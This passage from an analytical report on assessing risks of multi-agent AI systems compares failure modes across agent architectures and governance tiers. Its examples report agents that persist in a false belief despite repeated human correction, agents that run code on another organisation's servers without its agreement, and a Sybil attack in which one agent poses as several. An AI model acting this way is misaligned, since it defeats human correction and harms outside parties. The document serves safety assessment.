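| Failure mode | Single agent | Coordinator with specialists | Swarm working on one task | Separate agents with their own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's error passes down the line | high | high | high | high |
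| Agents misunderstand one another or lose information | – | high | high | high |
| Similar models fail in the same way | – | high | high | high |
| Agents conform to a false consensus | – | some | high | high |
| Agents misjudge what others know or intend | – | some | high | high |
| Agents' separate goals lead to a poor joint result | – | some | some | high |

This is the guidance's most direct attempt to derive failures from structure, but it is rather coarse. Once there is more than one agent, the first three rows are the same for every arrangement. The third row should depend on which models the agents use, not on how they are arranged. A coordinator and three specialists from different companies may have less of this problem than a swarm of copies, though accurate models from different companies also tend to share mistakes. Reid and colleagues note that the choice of model is critical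 to a system's behaviour, but leave it out of the comparison because it does not change which arrangement a system has.

They include some things that Agentology leaves out, such as whether agents remember earlier interactions. They do not present the table as a measure of risk. To estimate how likely a failure is, they recommend moving gradually from simulations to limited use, comparing the results with a suitable baseline, and having testers try to break the system.

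A second report covers agents that belong to different organisations. The Gradient Institute also wrote this one, and the Australian government published it in August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, it is the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts systems into three tiers by who controls the agents:

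| Tier | Who sets the rules | New problem at this tier | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation that runs every agent | agents misunderstand one another or pass on errors | messages in a fixed format, a mixture of models, saved states to return to |
| Federated governance | several organisations under an agreement | agents serve owners with different interests | shared monitoring, and automatic stops when prices move in step |
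| Open environments | nobody | agents cannot tell whom they are dealing with, and may damage what they all use | identities tied to a real person or organisation |

One of its examples shows how an ordinary file can become a link between agents. In a public experiment, several agents shared a file system. One made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and the file had been damaged, and they all began trying to recover it. They kept trying even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Because the file was empty, checking its contents would have revealed nothing false.

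An example from the open tier shows the opposite problem, a diagram with too many agents. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers several identities, which then vouch for one another. If it registered four, an assessor working from the records would draw it as four agents that agree independently.

The available controls also depend on a system's structure. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources holds that they depend entirely on how much governance the agents share, not on their architecture, task or scale. But the exchange that paused E-mini trading in 2010 did not govern any of the traders' programs. It could act because every trade passed through a component that it owned. Finding such a component requires examining the system's structure, and its owner may be able to limit the damage even where no one controls the agents.

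The tier can also change while a system is running. OpenAI's agents began as one company's agents in a closed test, which is the first tier. They later ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which affected an organisation that had not agreed to be involved. An organisation that assigns a tier only at launch may prepare for the wrong failures, so it also has to check which new connections its agents can make.

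### From a diagram to a risk estimate

Structural analysis is good at finding what is missing from a system. A diagram of SyRI would have shown no route for a wrong label to be reported to the people who could correct it, because the people labelled did not know about it. Finding this gap requires no theory of emergence and no estimate of how often SyRI was wrong, and the obvious remedy is to tell people about their labels and let them object. Similarly, a diagram of the electricity scenario would show that half a million batteries react to one price with nothing to spread out their responses.

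It can also find components that several agents share, such as the data behind three agencies' labels, and links through things nobody regards as a means of communication, such as a software store or an empty file. In each case the assessor learns where to look. But almost every large system has shared components and loops with nothing to slow them, and most of these do little harm most of the time. The stop orders that deepened the 2010 crash, for example, are also part of ordinary trading. If assessors treated every loop as a serious risk, their list of risks would be too long to act on.

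Ranking the items on such a list requires a probability for each. Testing can provide estimates for common failures, but not easily for rare ones. If a team of agents fails in 3% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 test runs will all succeed (0.97¹⁰⁰). A hundred clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would mean about 30 failures in 1,000 uses. This also assumes that the test resembles real use. A test with too few agents, or with prices fixed in advance, could miss the failure even over thousands of runs.

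Severity depends largely on things outside the system of agents. A sudden demand for 2,500 megawatts could cause a blackout if grid operators do not have that much in reserve, but is otherwise a nuisance. A "high risk" label may lead to a letter asking for more documents, or it may stop someone's rent payment for three months. In each example, the agents, shared data and feedback could be the same whichever outcome follows. An assessor has to ask the people who depend on the system how long they could manage without it, because its developers are unlikely to know.

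Probability estimates also go out of date faster than diagrams of which agents are connected. Reid and colleagues warn that a new version of a model can change the behaviour of a whole group, because the other agents had adapted to the old one. They advise retesting every updated agent. If twenty organisations each update their agents once a month, the group changes on average about every day and a half, while the diagram stays the same. No single organisation could keep the estimate current, since each knows only about its own updates.
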